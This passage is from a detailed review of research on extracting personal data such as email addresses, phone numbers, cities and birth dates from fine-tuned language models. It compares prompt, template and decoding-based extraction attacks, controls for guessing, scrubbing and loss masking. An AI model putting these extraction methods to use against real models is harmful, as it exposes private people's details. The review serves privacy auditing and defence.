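| GPT-Neo | 1,393 | 2,477 | 2,513 |
| OpenELM | 3,523 | 5,568 | 5,294 |
| Phi-2 | 5,119 | 5,732 | 6,079 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 1,254 more addresses is the gain on Phi-2 over one of the weaker earlier methods. The gain over the best earlier method, which used snippets of web pages as prefixes, was 347 addresses, or 6%. For phone numbers, the gain on the same model was 18%. Across all models, datasets and types of data, the better of two versions of the attack beat every earlier method in 17 of 24 comparisons.

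The new prompts are more useful as an addition to older methods than as a replacement for them. On GPT-Neo, they found 534 addresses that neither Lukas and colleagues' method nor Carlini and colleagues' best method found, but Carlini and colleagues' best method found 516 that the other two missed. An auditor who relies on any single set of prompts will therefore underestimate the leakage. More queries also help, but with diminishing returns. With five times as many texts, the number of addresses extracted from GPT-Neo rose from about 2,500 to about 4,000.

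Without the target's probabilities, the attacker can still use the 20 prompts equally often. On GPT-Neo this found 2,415 addresses, slightly fewer than the best earlier method, so the small advantage on that model came from choosing the prompt in each round. Three-token prompts found fewer addresses than one-token prompts, probably because a longer prompt limits what the model writes about. This helps someone looking for one person's address but hinders someone who wants as many as possible.

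Some of the same researchers have since reported more leakage than prompts alone can produce. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal activations as it generates text, which requires more than gray-box access.

### True prefixes, templates and worked examples

To find a particular person's email address, the attacker has to include something about that person in the prefix. Nakka and colleagues compared several ways to do this on the same 308 people from the Enron emails. They mainly attacked GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It had not been fine-tuned, but its training data, the Pile, includes these emails. They later fine-tuned it on the emails and repeated the attacks.

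A true prefix is the text that comes before the email address in the training data. A template is a stock phrase with the person's name in it. Before the template, the attacker can add worked examples that pair other people's names with their correct addresses, or a passage from someone else's email, which makes the prompt look more like the training data.

The table gives the share of addresses recovered. The single-query figures are for the best query in each series. The series had 440 queries per person for worked examples and 256 for the other methods.

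| Prefix | What the attacker must already have | Original model, one query | Original model, all queries | Fine-tuned model, one query | Fine-tuned model, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prefix | The text before the address | 15.6% | 39.0% | 49.6% | 73.1% |
| Template | The person's name | 2.6% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| Template with worked examples | The name, and other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% | 27.9% | 60.4% |
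| Template with someone else's email | The name, and text from other people's emails | 8.8% | 26.0% | 29.9% | 58.4% |

(The paper also gives the 39.0% figure as 33.6% in another table.)

Fine-tuning mattered more than the choice of prefix. After 256 queries, an attacker who knew only a name recovered more addresses from the fine-tuned model than an attacker who had the true text recovered from the original model. Extra knowledge also helped less after fine-tuning. Worked examples raised the template's success from 14.0% to 23.4% on the original model, but only from 58.1% to 60.4% on the fine-tuned one, even though they used more queries.

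The details of a prompt can matter as much as its type. The best template resembled an email header, a form common in the Enron collection. Two well-chosen worked examples did about as well as 32. Made-up examples with fake mail domains did much worse than real ones, which suggests that someone who has seen none of the private emails would do worse than the table implies.

Making many queries instead of one raised the success rates on the original model by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4. The rates rise because an attack counts as successful if any of its answers is right. Suppose each of ten prompts extracts the addresses of four people out of 100. The total is 4% if they all extract the same four addresses and 40% if none of the addresses overlap. Real prompts fall in between. For the template and true-prefix attacks, the researchers also sampled 64 answers to each prompt, which adds variety.

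The largest gain, from 2.6% to 14.0%, is partly due to a low starting point, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token and makes a single answer less reliable. Without sampling, the best template recovered 3.9% of addresses in one query. Measured against that, the gain was about 3.6-fold. For true prefixes, the best single query without sampling reached 21.5%, which reduces the gain from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold. An attacker must also work out which of as many as 256 candidate addresses for each person is right, perhaps by sending emails to them.

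Keum and colleagues' attacker needs no information about anyone in the data, but can't choose whose details come out. The name needed to fill in a template is easy to get. A true prefix, or the redacted sentence that Lukas and colleagues' reconstruction attack requires, is realistically available mainly to an insider or someone with a censored copy of the documents. Researchers have used medical and legal models to study the separate problem of what an attacker can do with other facts about a named person, such as a patient's illness.

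### Memorised, already public or guessed

A fine-tuned model can output a correct email address that it didn't memorise during fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the base model may have memorised the address already. The model may also have built the address from the owner's name and a company's domain, since many addresses have that form.

Base models can already produce some of these addresses. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the original GPT-J a blank email header 5,000 times, and it produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails. GPT-Neo was also trained on the Pile, and Keum and colleagues used it both as a target and as the stand-in. Some of the Enron addresses they recovered from the fine-tuned GPT-Neo may therefore come from its original training. The stand-in had also been trained on emails from the collection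 under attack, which may have made it easier to find good prompts. Keum and colleagues describe no step that removes addresses the base model could already produce, so their totals may overstate what fine-tuning leaked. Their comparison between methods is still fair because every method attacked the same models.

Lukas and colleagues tried to exclude personal data that the model could produce without fine-tuning. They had a public model write 50,000 texts and ignored any personal data that appeared in them. In the reconstruction and inference tests, they left out every case that the model got right before fine-tuning. This also removes many guesses, such as a name that the model can infer from a web address in the same email. A sample of 50,000 texts still misses strings that the base model rarely produces, and the method wrongly discards a private person's name if a famous actor shares it.

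It is hard to rule out that a model guessed an email address instead of recalling it. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) excluded addresses at Enron's own domain because nearly all of them follow one pattern. It then tested GPT-Neo models, without fine-tuning, on 3,238 other people from the emails. The largest model got 8.8% of addresses right when given the 200 tokens before the address, and at most 1.2% when given only a name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports similarly low figures for a model with 20 billion parameters, which correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers.

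The share of email addresses the model got right rose to 37.1% when Huang and colleagues gave it five examples from the same domain. But applying common name patterns to the same information gave the right address 46.9% of the time, so an attacker would have done better with this simple rule than with the model. Only 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers did not follow the standard patterns.

To check whether the 1.2% was also guesswork, the researchers repeated the test on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data. The rate fell to 0.2%. The model had therefore memorised some addresses, though not many.

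Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, take the objection much further. They tested multilingual models trained on web text, using prompts in 32 languages, and measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the largest model completed an email address correctly from its true prefix, the average overlap was 0.90, compared with 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In many successful cases, the text before the phone number contained a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

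Luo and colleagues also tested 16,826 samples with addresses the models had never seen. At any given level of overlap, the largest model completed these about as often as it completed addresses from its training data. If a model does equally well on both, its successes are not evidence of memorisation. They conclude that most reported leaks of this kind are pattern completion.

This conclusion is convincing for the web text they studied, but less so for the Enron emails. With GPT-J, the average overlap on those emails was 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for wrong ones, a much smaller gap than on the web text. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a model guessed, since it may have memorised an address that resembles its owner's name. They also did not test fine-tuned models, which tend to memorise more of their training data.

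The cleanest control is to compare two otherwise matched models, only one of which was trained on the data. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this control to test an attack that retrains the model. The attack raised recovery of Enron email addresses from 42% to 63% in a model that had already been trained on them, and had no effect on one that hadn't.

Nakka and colleagues used two other controls. They chose people who all had different mail domains, so that worked examples could not reveal the target address's domain. In the original list of 3,333 people, almost 45% had addresses at the 30 most common domains. They also repeated the attacks on the phone numbers of 436 people, since a phone number can't be inferred from a name.

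| Prefix, after 256 queries | Email addresses, original model | Email addresses, fine-tuned model | Phone numbers, original model | Phone numbers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prefix | 39.0% | 73.1% | 11.7% | 62.3% |
| Template with the name | 14.0% | 58.1% | 0.5% | 11.2% |

With a template, the fine-tuned model leaked email addresses at about five times the rate of phone numbers. Much of that difference is probably because email addresses can be guessed from names, although the scoring was also strict, since every digit had to match. Lukas and colleagues' private model similarly leaked some Enron email addresses but no phone numbers. The high rate for phone numbers with true prefixes may include cases like those Luo and colleagues found, where the prefix contains a nearly identical fax number. A template contains no such clue, so the rise from 0.5% to 11.2% is strong evidence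 that fine-tuning made the model memorise some people's numbers and connect them with their names.

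## Recovering one person's details from medical and legal chat models

It is hard to tell whether a model memorised details from the Enron emails during fine-tuning or before it. Furukawa and Oprea avoided this problem by inventing the details they later tried to recover. They fine-tuned chat models on conversations in which patients and legal clients ask for help. They then acted as an attacker who knows a person's name and wants that person's email address, home city or date of birth. This attacker has gray-box access but no base model to compare with.

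With 50 guesses per person, the method found the right email address for 15.85% of the people in the medical conversations and the right date of birth for 0.19%. About half of the correct email addresses may have been guessed rather than memorised, because the base model, which was not trained on the conversations, got 7.88% of the addresses right.

### Real questions, invented people

The medical questions come from MedRedQA, a set of questions and answers from Reddit, and the legal ones from a similar set of requests for legal advice. Each original exchange is one question and one answer, with no names or addresses. Furukawa and Oprea used a large Llama model to continue each exchange with requests that would naturally involve personal details. For example, a patient who has asked about stomach pain might ask for nearby clinics and then for a draft email to the doctor, and a legal client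 might ask for a draft court petition.

Everyone in the conversations has an invented profile with a name, email address, phone number, date of birth and home address. Patients also have an insurance policy number, and legal clients have a social security number. Each person takes part in between two and three conversations on average, so the researchers had to keep the stories consistent. For example, someone who doesn't smoke in one conversation would not ask a heavy smoker's question in another.

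They also made the email addresses hard to guess, using a program that seldom joined a first and last name directly and added extra digits and letters. By contrast, when Luo and colleagues' web-trained models recovered email addresses from names, about 80% of the addresses were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign closely matched the name. An attacker could guess many such addresses without a model.

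The main target was Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned it for ten passes over the data but attacked the version from the fifth pass, which had the lowest loss on unseen conversations and is therefore the one a careful operator would deploy. They made sure the personal details appeared in the assistant's replies, because fine-tuning on conversations usually teaches the model to predict only the replies.

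### Why ordinary decoding misses the right answer

An attacker could give the model an unfinished sentence about the target and collect likely endings with top-k sampling or beam search. Furukawa and Oprea identify two faults in this approach.

Beam search can discard the right answer before it is complete. Suppose a patient called Ben Reyes lives in Topeka, which the model writes as two tokens, "Top" and "eka". After "Ben Reyes lives in", the model gives "San" a probability of 0.20 and "Top" only 0.03, so a narrow search drops "Top". But "San" can lead to San Diego, San Jose, San Antonio and many other places, none with a total probability above 0.02. The probability of "eka" after "Top" is 0.95, so Topeka has a total probability of 0.0285, higher than any city that begins with "San".

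Common answers can also outrank the true one. In the same example, Houston might have a probability of 0.06, about twice that of Topeka, simply because so much text mentions Houston.

The researchers' method, COVA, reduces early losses by keeping many more unfinished answers and letting them become whole strings before comparing them. To correct for common answers, it also measures each answer's probability after a general sentence without the name. Suppose that sentence gives Houston a probability of 0.07 and Topeka 0.0005. Adding Ben Reyes's name has then made Houston slightly less likely and Topeka 57 times as likely, so Topeka moves up the list. This is like comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, except that both probabilities come from the fine-tuned model. However, the correction also pushes Houston down the list for patients who really live there.

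The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 guesses when the attacker had only a name. The last column gives COVA's results on the base model, which the researchers used only to measure how often guesswork succeeds.

| Detail | Top-k sampling | Beam search | COVA | COVA on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, medical | 4.03% | 10.07% | 15.85% | 7.88% |
| City, medical | 8.60% | 6.85% | 15.74% | 11.08% |
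| Date of birth, medical | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.19% | 0.00% |
| Email address, legal | 5.12% | 10.58% | 14.88% | 6.12% |
| City, legal | 15.87% | 6.70% | 35.95% | 30.38% |
| Date of birth, legal | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.16% |

COVA helped most with cities. Furukawa and Oprea attribute this to the varying length of city names and to the few common places that dominate the model's guesses, the two problems COVA was designed to correct. On another model, Llama 3.1 8B, COVA also raised the rate for medical email addresses from 12.26% with beam search to 19.79%.

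COVA's advantage over beam search is much smaller when the attacker has few guesses. With five guesses, COVA found 4.64% of medical email addresses and beam search found 4.03%. The advantage also shrinks when the attacker knows more. When the attacker had the original text before the address, beam search found slightly more at five guesses (7.90% against 7.30%), and COVA found more at 50 (19.93% against 17.77%).

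Part of the gap between COVA and beam search at 50 guesses may exist because COVA keeps several times as many unfinished strings as the beam search in this comparison. A wider beam might have narrowed the gap somewhat. Given only a name, beam search found 9.98% of medical addresses in 25 guesses and 10.07% in 50, so the last 25 guesses added very little.

### How much the attacker needs to know

A real attacker may know more than a name. A colleague might have heard about someone's illness, for instance, and a clerk might have a censored copy of the file. Furukawa and Oprea tested six levels of knowledge, all of which include the name:

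- **Name only:** nothing else about the person.
- **Demographics:** background facts such as age, gender, race, height and weight.
- **Keywords:** fewer than ten words about the illness or legal dispute.
- **Summary:** one or two sentences about it.
- **Format:** text that resembles the training conversations but describes a generic problem, such as a headache, instead of the person's own.
- **Redacted record:** the original text leading up to the missing detail, without the other personal details.

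The next table shows how often COVA had the right answer among 50 guesses, rounded to one decimal place.

| What the attacker has | Email, medical | City, medical | Date of birth, medical | Email, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 15.9% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 14.9% |
| Demographics | 21.1% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 19.1% |
| Keywords | 21.0% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 12.4% |
| Summary | 20.7% | 20.0% | 0.4% | 11.7% |
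| Format | 21.1% | 22.3% | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| Redacted record | 20.8% | 22.6% | 2.6% | 13.6% |

For medical email addresses, any addition to the name raised the rate to about 21%. A few keywords worked as well as the original text. A passage in the right format about a generic headache also did, so the improvement can't depend mainly on facts about the patient's illness. An outsider who has used the chatbot could probably imitate its format without knowing anything about the target.

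The legal results are less clear. Attackers who knew about the dispute recovered fewer email addresses than those who had only a name, but these figures give each person equal weight. The comparison of decoding methods apparently counts each attempt equally, and its scores are 20.08% with the redacted legal records and 17.49% with the summaries, both better than with a name alone. Furukawa and Oprea fairly conclude that partial knowledge can help, but the legal data don't support a simple ranking of what is most useful to know.

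Dates of birth were nearly safe at every level. Given a patient's name, the attack on medical records found the date 0.2% of the time, about the same as 50 random guesses among the roughly 22,000 dates in 60 years. Telling the model the patient's age raised the rate to 1.5%, but an attacker who knows the age could do better by guessing at random. Knowing someone's age on a given day narrows their date of birth to a period of 365 days, and 50 guesses from that period have a 14% chance of being right. Only the 2.6% rate with the redacted record gives much sign that the model had memorised dates.

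The researchers also tried putting eight worked examples with other people's details before the question. They took the examples from public data, since an outsider has no private ones. The examples cut COVA's success rate from 15.85% to 7.97% on medical email addresses and from 14.88% to 3.88% on legal ones, but raised it from 35.95% to 41.92% on legal clients' cities. The worked examples that had helped Nakka and colleagues came from the same collection as the targets, so worked examples seem to help mainly an attacker who already has some of the private data.

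### Leakage or guesswork

Furukawa and Oprea subtract the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's to estimate how much of the recovery is due to fine-tuning. For medical email addresses, when only the person's name is known, this leaves 7.97 percentage points of the 15.85% recovery rate. For legal clients' cities, it leaves 5.57 points of 35.95%, because a few cities are so common in the legal data that the base model could find the right one for 30.38% of people.

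The remaining points show that fine-tuning made the model better at producing the right details, but some of that improvement may not come from memorising individuals. A model trained on many addresses from one generator can learn how the generator builds them and which cities are common among a firm's clients. Both would improve its guesses about people who are not in the data. This would resemble the pattern completion that Luo and colleagues found in web-trained models.

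A stricter control would be to test the fine-tuned model on other invented people whose details came from the same generator but whom the researchers had left out of training. If it did equally well on them, it would have learned the generator's patterns rather than memorised individual people's details. Email addresses with random letters are the best evidence of memorisation in this study, because knowing how the generator works isn't enough to predict them.

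The subtraction can also mislead when the base model scores poorly for an unrelated reason. The researchers repeated the tests on a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning increased leakage in this version too, but the base version sometimes produced too few valid city names when the prompt contained only a person's name. The researchers point out that this low score made the effect of fine-tuning on cities look larger than it was.

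*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) checks each document separately to identify the people whose details leaked, which subtracting one overall rate from another doesn't do. Maricato gave Pythia 6.9B the text before an email address or phone number in 500 documents from its original training data, and sampled 32 continuations for each. He counted a leak only if the same address or number appeared after the true prefix and not after an unrelated one. Pythia reproduced 26.7% of the email addresses after the true prefix. It also wrote 5.4% of the addresses after the unrelated prefix, which left 21.3% counted as leaks.

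This check is good at excluding common strings, such as a company's general enquiries address, but it can't exclude an address that the model guesses from a person's name. The true prefix may contain the name while the unrelated prefix doesn't, so a correct guess would still pass. Maricato's check and Furukawa and Oprea's subtraction therefore exclude different kinds of false leak, and an auditor could use both.

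### What 50 guesses are worth

An attacker who has the right address among 50 guesses still doesn't know which one it is. With 50 guesses for each of 1,000 named patients, the attacker would have up to 50,000 addresses, of which about 160 would be right, compared with about 80 from the base model. With five guesses each, the attacker would have up to 5,000 addresses, of which 46 would be right, compared with 25 from the base model.

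Whether such a list is useful depends on the detail and on whether the attacker can tolerate wrong answers. A fraudster can send a message to all 50 addresses without knowing which is right. Someone who has to give a date of birth to pass a security check will probably get only a few tries, so the rate at five guesses is more relevant, and for dates of birth it was close to zero. Fifty possible home cities reveal little by themselves, though an attacker who knows the person's state could shorten the list considerably. Furukawa and Oprea similarly note that an attacker with a short list of possible dates of birth could narrow it further by knowing the person's approximate age.

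A patient's illness may be more valuable to an attacker than the patient's email address, which is often available elsewhere. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied attackers trying to learn a patient's illness. They tested a model further trained on 378,000 clinical notes against attackers whose knowledge ranged from basic demographics to fragments of leaked notes. Given only routine details of a visit (the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider's name and the practice's location), the model reproduced a lot of memorised text from the patient's records.

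The same details also helped to reveal sensitive diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. When a diagnosis is rare, many of the people who score highly will not have it, so an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the patients flagged for abortion had one. Some of the signal could also come from inference, since a specialist's name can suggest why a patient saw them. A correct inference can still harm the patient as much as a memorised record.

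### Model size, model family and repetition

Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and attacked each with a summary of the patient's symptoms. The larger models leaked more. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the share of email addresses found within five guesses.

| Model | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.61 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4.78 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +13.84 points |

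The largest model's gain with five guesses exceeds the 7B model's gain with 50 guesses and only a name. The headline result of 15.85% could therefore understate the risk from larger models, although three models from one family are too few to predict how quickly leakage grows with model size. The 3B model's small drop also shows that half-point differences can occur in either direction.

Leakage also varied by model family. Llama 3.1 8B leaked email addresses at about the same rate as Qwen 2.5 7B, while DeepSeek LLM 7B, a similar-sized model, gained very little from fine-tuning. Llama leaked more dates of birth and Qwen more cities.

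Furukawa and Oprea also attacked a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they fine-tuned and queried through Google's interface. The interface returns the probabilities of only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step and can't score a string chosen by the attacker, so they had to leave out the correction for common answers. With only a name and 50 guesses, the attack still found 13.18% of medical email addresses, compared with 5.45% for the model before fine-tuning. That is nearly the same gain as for Qwen 2.5 7B, so showing only the top 20 probabilities is a weak defence. Removing the probabilities would stop this attack in its present form, but not Furukawa and Oprea's later poisoning attack, which needs only text and targets other users' questions instead of one person's details.

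Repeating a detail in the training data had no consistent effect on how often it leaked. Lukas and colleagues had found that an item occurring twice as often leaked about twice as often, but the email addresses and cities here followed no common pattern across the medical and legal data. Furukawa and Oprea suggest several reasons, including that no detail appeared more than about ten times in their data, while earlier studies went up to 100 copies. Earlier studies also counted any leaked string as a success, but in this study the model had to connect the string with the right person.

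### What scrubbing misses and what it costs

The researchers tested only one defence, scrubbing. They used Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft that finds personal data and replaces it with labels. It masked every email address and 99% of phone numbers, but missed 38% of locations. The failure rate for locations rises to 47% if wrong labels are also counted.

The program also masked a lot of harmless text. It caught every date of birth, but only 13% of the items it masked as dates or times were correct. The rest included postcodes and quantities of medicine, which are useful for a medical chatbot to learn.

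Scrubbing raised perplexity only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.47 on new medical replies and from 2.25 to 2.37 on legal ones. The damage was much clearer when users supplied personal details and wanted the model to use them. For example, a patient might ask for an email that includes a phone number, and the scrubbed model might write a label where the number should be. The ordinary model never did this, but only 64.3% of the scrubbed model's replies to these medical requests and 84.8% of its replies to the legal ones were free of such labels.

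Furukawa and Oprea did not repeat their attack on the scrubbed models, but the likely results can be inferred from the scrubber's detection rates. A model can't memorise an email address during fine-tuning if the address is missing from the training data, so an attacker would have to guess, and guessing found about 8% of the medical addresses in 50 tries. Cities would probably still leak, because many of them stay in the data. The scrubber was most thorough with dates of birth, which the attack could hardly recover anyway, and least thorough with locations.

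## When the secret is in the question and when it is in the answer

The medical and legal chat models leaked details that appeared in their training replies. Chat fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the assistant's replies, so it matters whether a secret is in the user's question, the answer or both.

Researchers at OpenAI found that models memorised four-digit codes after 16 to 32 repetitions if the code appeared only in the answer. If the question also contained the code, the models copied it from there and barely memorised it, even after 512 repetitions.

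### Training on the answer alone

Let x be everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's question, and let y₁ to y_T be the tokens of the answer. The loss for one training example is then

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum covers only the answer. The question appears after the vertical bar because the model reads it as input, but the loss has no term for predicting it. Developers call this masking the question's tokens.

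Suppose the answer in a training example is "The door code for the Larch Street office is 4719." If the question doesn't contain the code, the model gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, and the four digits add 9.2 to the loss. The model can lower this loss only by storing the code in its weights. If the question does contain the code, a model that can copy gives each digit a probability close to 1 from the start, so there is almost no loss to reduce. If the code is in the question but not in the answer, the loss has no term for it.

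A masked question still affects how the weights change, because the model computes its answer from the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends masking partly because training on prompts can make a model memorise them. In its example, the developer has to add masking to the training tool as a separate component, so some fine-tuned models have probably trained on their users' questions by default.

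Furukawa and Oprea measured the difference in their study of poisoned mathematics and coding data. The table shows the share of training questions that each model reproduced almost word for word when the data was unpoisoned.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Loss on questions and answers | Loss on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
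| Qwen 2.5 7B, mixed | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |

Masking cut the rate by between a third and two thirds, but it stayed above the base model's rate in all four cases. Some of the remaining difference may be guesswork, since learning to answer a certain kind of question may also make a model better at writing one. Masking also removed most of the benefit of poisoning. The highest rate with 100 poisoned examples fell from 6.48% to 1.70%. Attacks by a dishonest supplier of the base model also rely on training on users' questions.

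A model can leak training questions even if it was never trained to predict them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained this way on public mathematics problems. They gave it only the opening of its chat format and sampled 100,000 texts, some of which contained training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, though the researchers don't know why. An attacker who can sample 100,000 texts has a fair chance of seeing a question with a probability of 10⁻⁵.

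### Visible codes and hidden codes

The OpenAI experiments are the clearest test of how the question affects memorisation of the answer. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) put the secret in every answer, computed the loss only on the answers, and varied what the model could read about the secret before each answer.

Their first task was to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. They used Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and a training sequence of 66,176 examples. Some of these were canaries, in which the sender's signature included a four-digit code. There were 64 different canaries, and they replaced ordinary emails, so that adding more copies did not lengthen the training. The draft email in the question contained the code in one of four forms:

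- as plain digits
- as a binary number of 14 digits
- as four names of fruit, most of which depended on the sum of two neighbouring digits
- not at all, with a label in its place

After training, the researchers hid the code in the question and ranked the true code against all 10,000 possible codes. The maximum exposure was therefore 13.29 bits, and a code that was not in the training data would score about 1 bit.

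When each canary appeared 64 times, greedy decoding recovered all 64 codes from every model trained with the code blanked out, and none from the models trained with the code in any other form. Exposure was highest for blanked-out codes, lower for the two encodings and no better than chance for plain digits, however often the canary appeared.

The models trained on plain digits had learned to copy the code from the question. When the researchers changed the code in a canary's question, Qwen3 1.7B always wrote the new code.

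The same contrast appeared in tasks where fine-tuning made the models more useful. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to classify questions from bank customers, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 93%. Qwen3 14B learned to answer questions about financial tables. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which also reads images, learned to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. Its secrets were longer codes of letters and digits. The table shows the median exposure with the code hidden during the test.

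| Model | Code blanked out in training | Code visible in training | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.29 after 16 appearances | 1.18 after 64 | 13.29 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.29 after 32 appearances | 0.87 after 512 | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.29 after 4 appearances | 1.39 after 128 | 14.29 |

With 512 copies of each canary, nearly two thirds of Qwen3 14B's training examples were canaries, but the model still associated the codes with their owners no better than chance.

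Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B could already copy all 256 codes that the researchers gave them as digits. A visible code therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, which may explain why fine-tuning does little to make the models memorise it. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model starting from random weights might memorise even visible codes, because it hasn't yet learned to copy, but they did not test this.

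Before fine-tuning, neither model could decode the binary or fruit-name versions of the codes. Fine-tuning mostly trained them to match each version to its code. When the researchers moved one canary's fruit names into another canary's email, both models wrote the code that went with the fruit in all 64 tests. But of 256 codes that weren't in the training data, one model decoded only four from fruit names and the other only five, and neither decoded any from binary. They usually got the first digit right, but got the last one right only slightly more often than by chance.

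This is also memorisation, but it is mostly useful to an attacker who has the clue. A staff number built from a date of birth would be a real example of such a clue. Encoding a secret doesn't reliably protect it either. In the screenshot task, codes shown in binary reached nearly the maximum exposure after appearing more than 16 times, even with the clue hidden.

For a company, the riskier conversations are those in which the answer contains private details that haven't already appeared in the conversation. If a support worker looks up an account number in another system and types it into the reply, training pushes the model to memorise the number, whereas the model can simply copy a phone number that the customer has already typed. The medical and legal chats included requests to put the user's own details into a letter or email, which may have reduced leakage, but that study did not separate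 replies that repeated details from replies that introduced them.

### How often, how late and in what company

As expected, repeating blanked-out codes increased their exposure. GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure rose from 3.95 after four appearances to 8.90 after eight and reached the maximum after 16. But the same number of appearances could produce very different results, depending on when they came and what else was in the training data.

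The next table shows GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure after eight appearances. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the weights, was constant in one version. In the other, it fell towards zero by the end of training, as is common.

| When the canary appeared | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
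| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model memorised later examples more strongly, presumably because less training followed to overwrite them. The last examples hardly changed the weights when the rate fell during training. The two versions also started at different rates, so the shape of the schedule may not explain the whole difference. A company that adds its most sensitive records at the end of training could therefore make them much easier or much harder to extract, depending on the learning rate.

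The other canaries in a run also affected exposure. In the task with financial tables, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 1.07 when all the canaries appeared four times, and 13.29 when others appeared up to 256 times. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mixed run contained 2,720 canary examples and the other only 128.

A better-controlled experiment placed 64 canaries near the end of Qwen3 4B's training, eight times each, and kept the total fixed by adding a second group of the same size either just before or just after them. Putting the second group first raised exposure for 86% of the original canaries, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. In a single further run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each replaced the second group. Median exposure was then 1.16, lower than with no second group (1.91) and far below the 7.21 with the repeated group.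 So more frequent use of the format alone does not seem to explain the effect.

These results make it hard to name a safe number of copies. The Smart Reply researchers planted 100 secrets of the same type together, and each might have been harder to memorise if planted alone.

### Names in hospital records

In the OpenAI experiments, the secret was always part of the answer. Many organisations fine-tune models on documents full of names that aren't needed in the answer. For example, a hospital might train a model to write a follow-up plan from a patient's discharge letter. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such models memorise the names.

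Their main dataset was 26,306 German discharge letters from an orthopaedic department in Munich, written between 1996 and 2014. The model read each letter and wrote the follow-up plan. The researchers had removed personal data from the plans in the dataset. They also used 2,553 pathology reports from the same hospital and invented financial documents in seven languages.

Each model was given the 50 tokens before a name and continued the text with greedy decoding. A stronger version of the test added the name's first letter. A separate measure counted how often the output contained any name from the records, whether or not it was the right one. The table shows the number of names recovered from the discharge letters, including repeats. Only the columns for the right name use the first letter.

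| Model | Right name, before fine-tuning | Right name, after | Any name, before | Any name, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 | 945 | 4,803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 1,781 | 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 21 | 1,406 | 1,539 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 | 24 | 1,234 | 499 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 | 1,183 | 1,437 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 47 | 3,272 | 9,185 |

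Larger models tended to produce more correct names, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct names for the four smallest models and lowered it for the other three. Without the first letter, the numbers were tiny. Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after.

Szep and colleagues conclude that models can memorise names in the input, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The letters were private, so the base models could not have trained on them and must have succeeded by guessing common names or repeating names from the prefix. A fine-tuned model can do the same. The largest increase, from 25 to 91, also comes from a single training run, and four other runs of the same model gave between 29 and 36. All five runs recovered between 12 and 15 different names, while the base model recovered 15.

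Fine-tuning did make the models more confident. Llama 3.2 1B gave markedly higher probabilities to the tokens of the true names. However, as with the medical and legal chats, telling memorisation from better guessing would require a test on records left out of training.

Szep and colleagues removed personal data from the answers, but they don't say whether they masked the inputs, so it is also unclear which tokens counted towards the loss. They used SFTTrainer, the same tool as in the developers' handbook, where masking was a separate step. If they left that step out, they trained the model to predict every name in the letters. The names would then be "input-only" in the sense that the task didn't need them, but they would have counted towards the loss like any other text.

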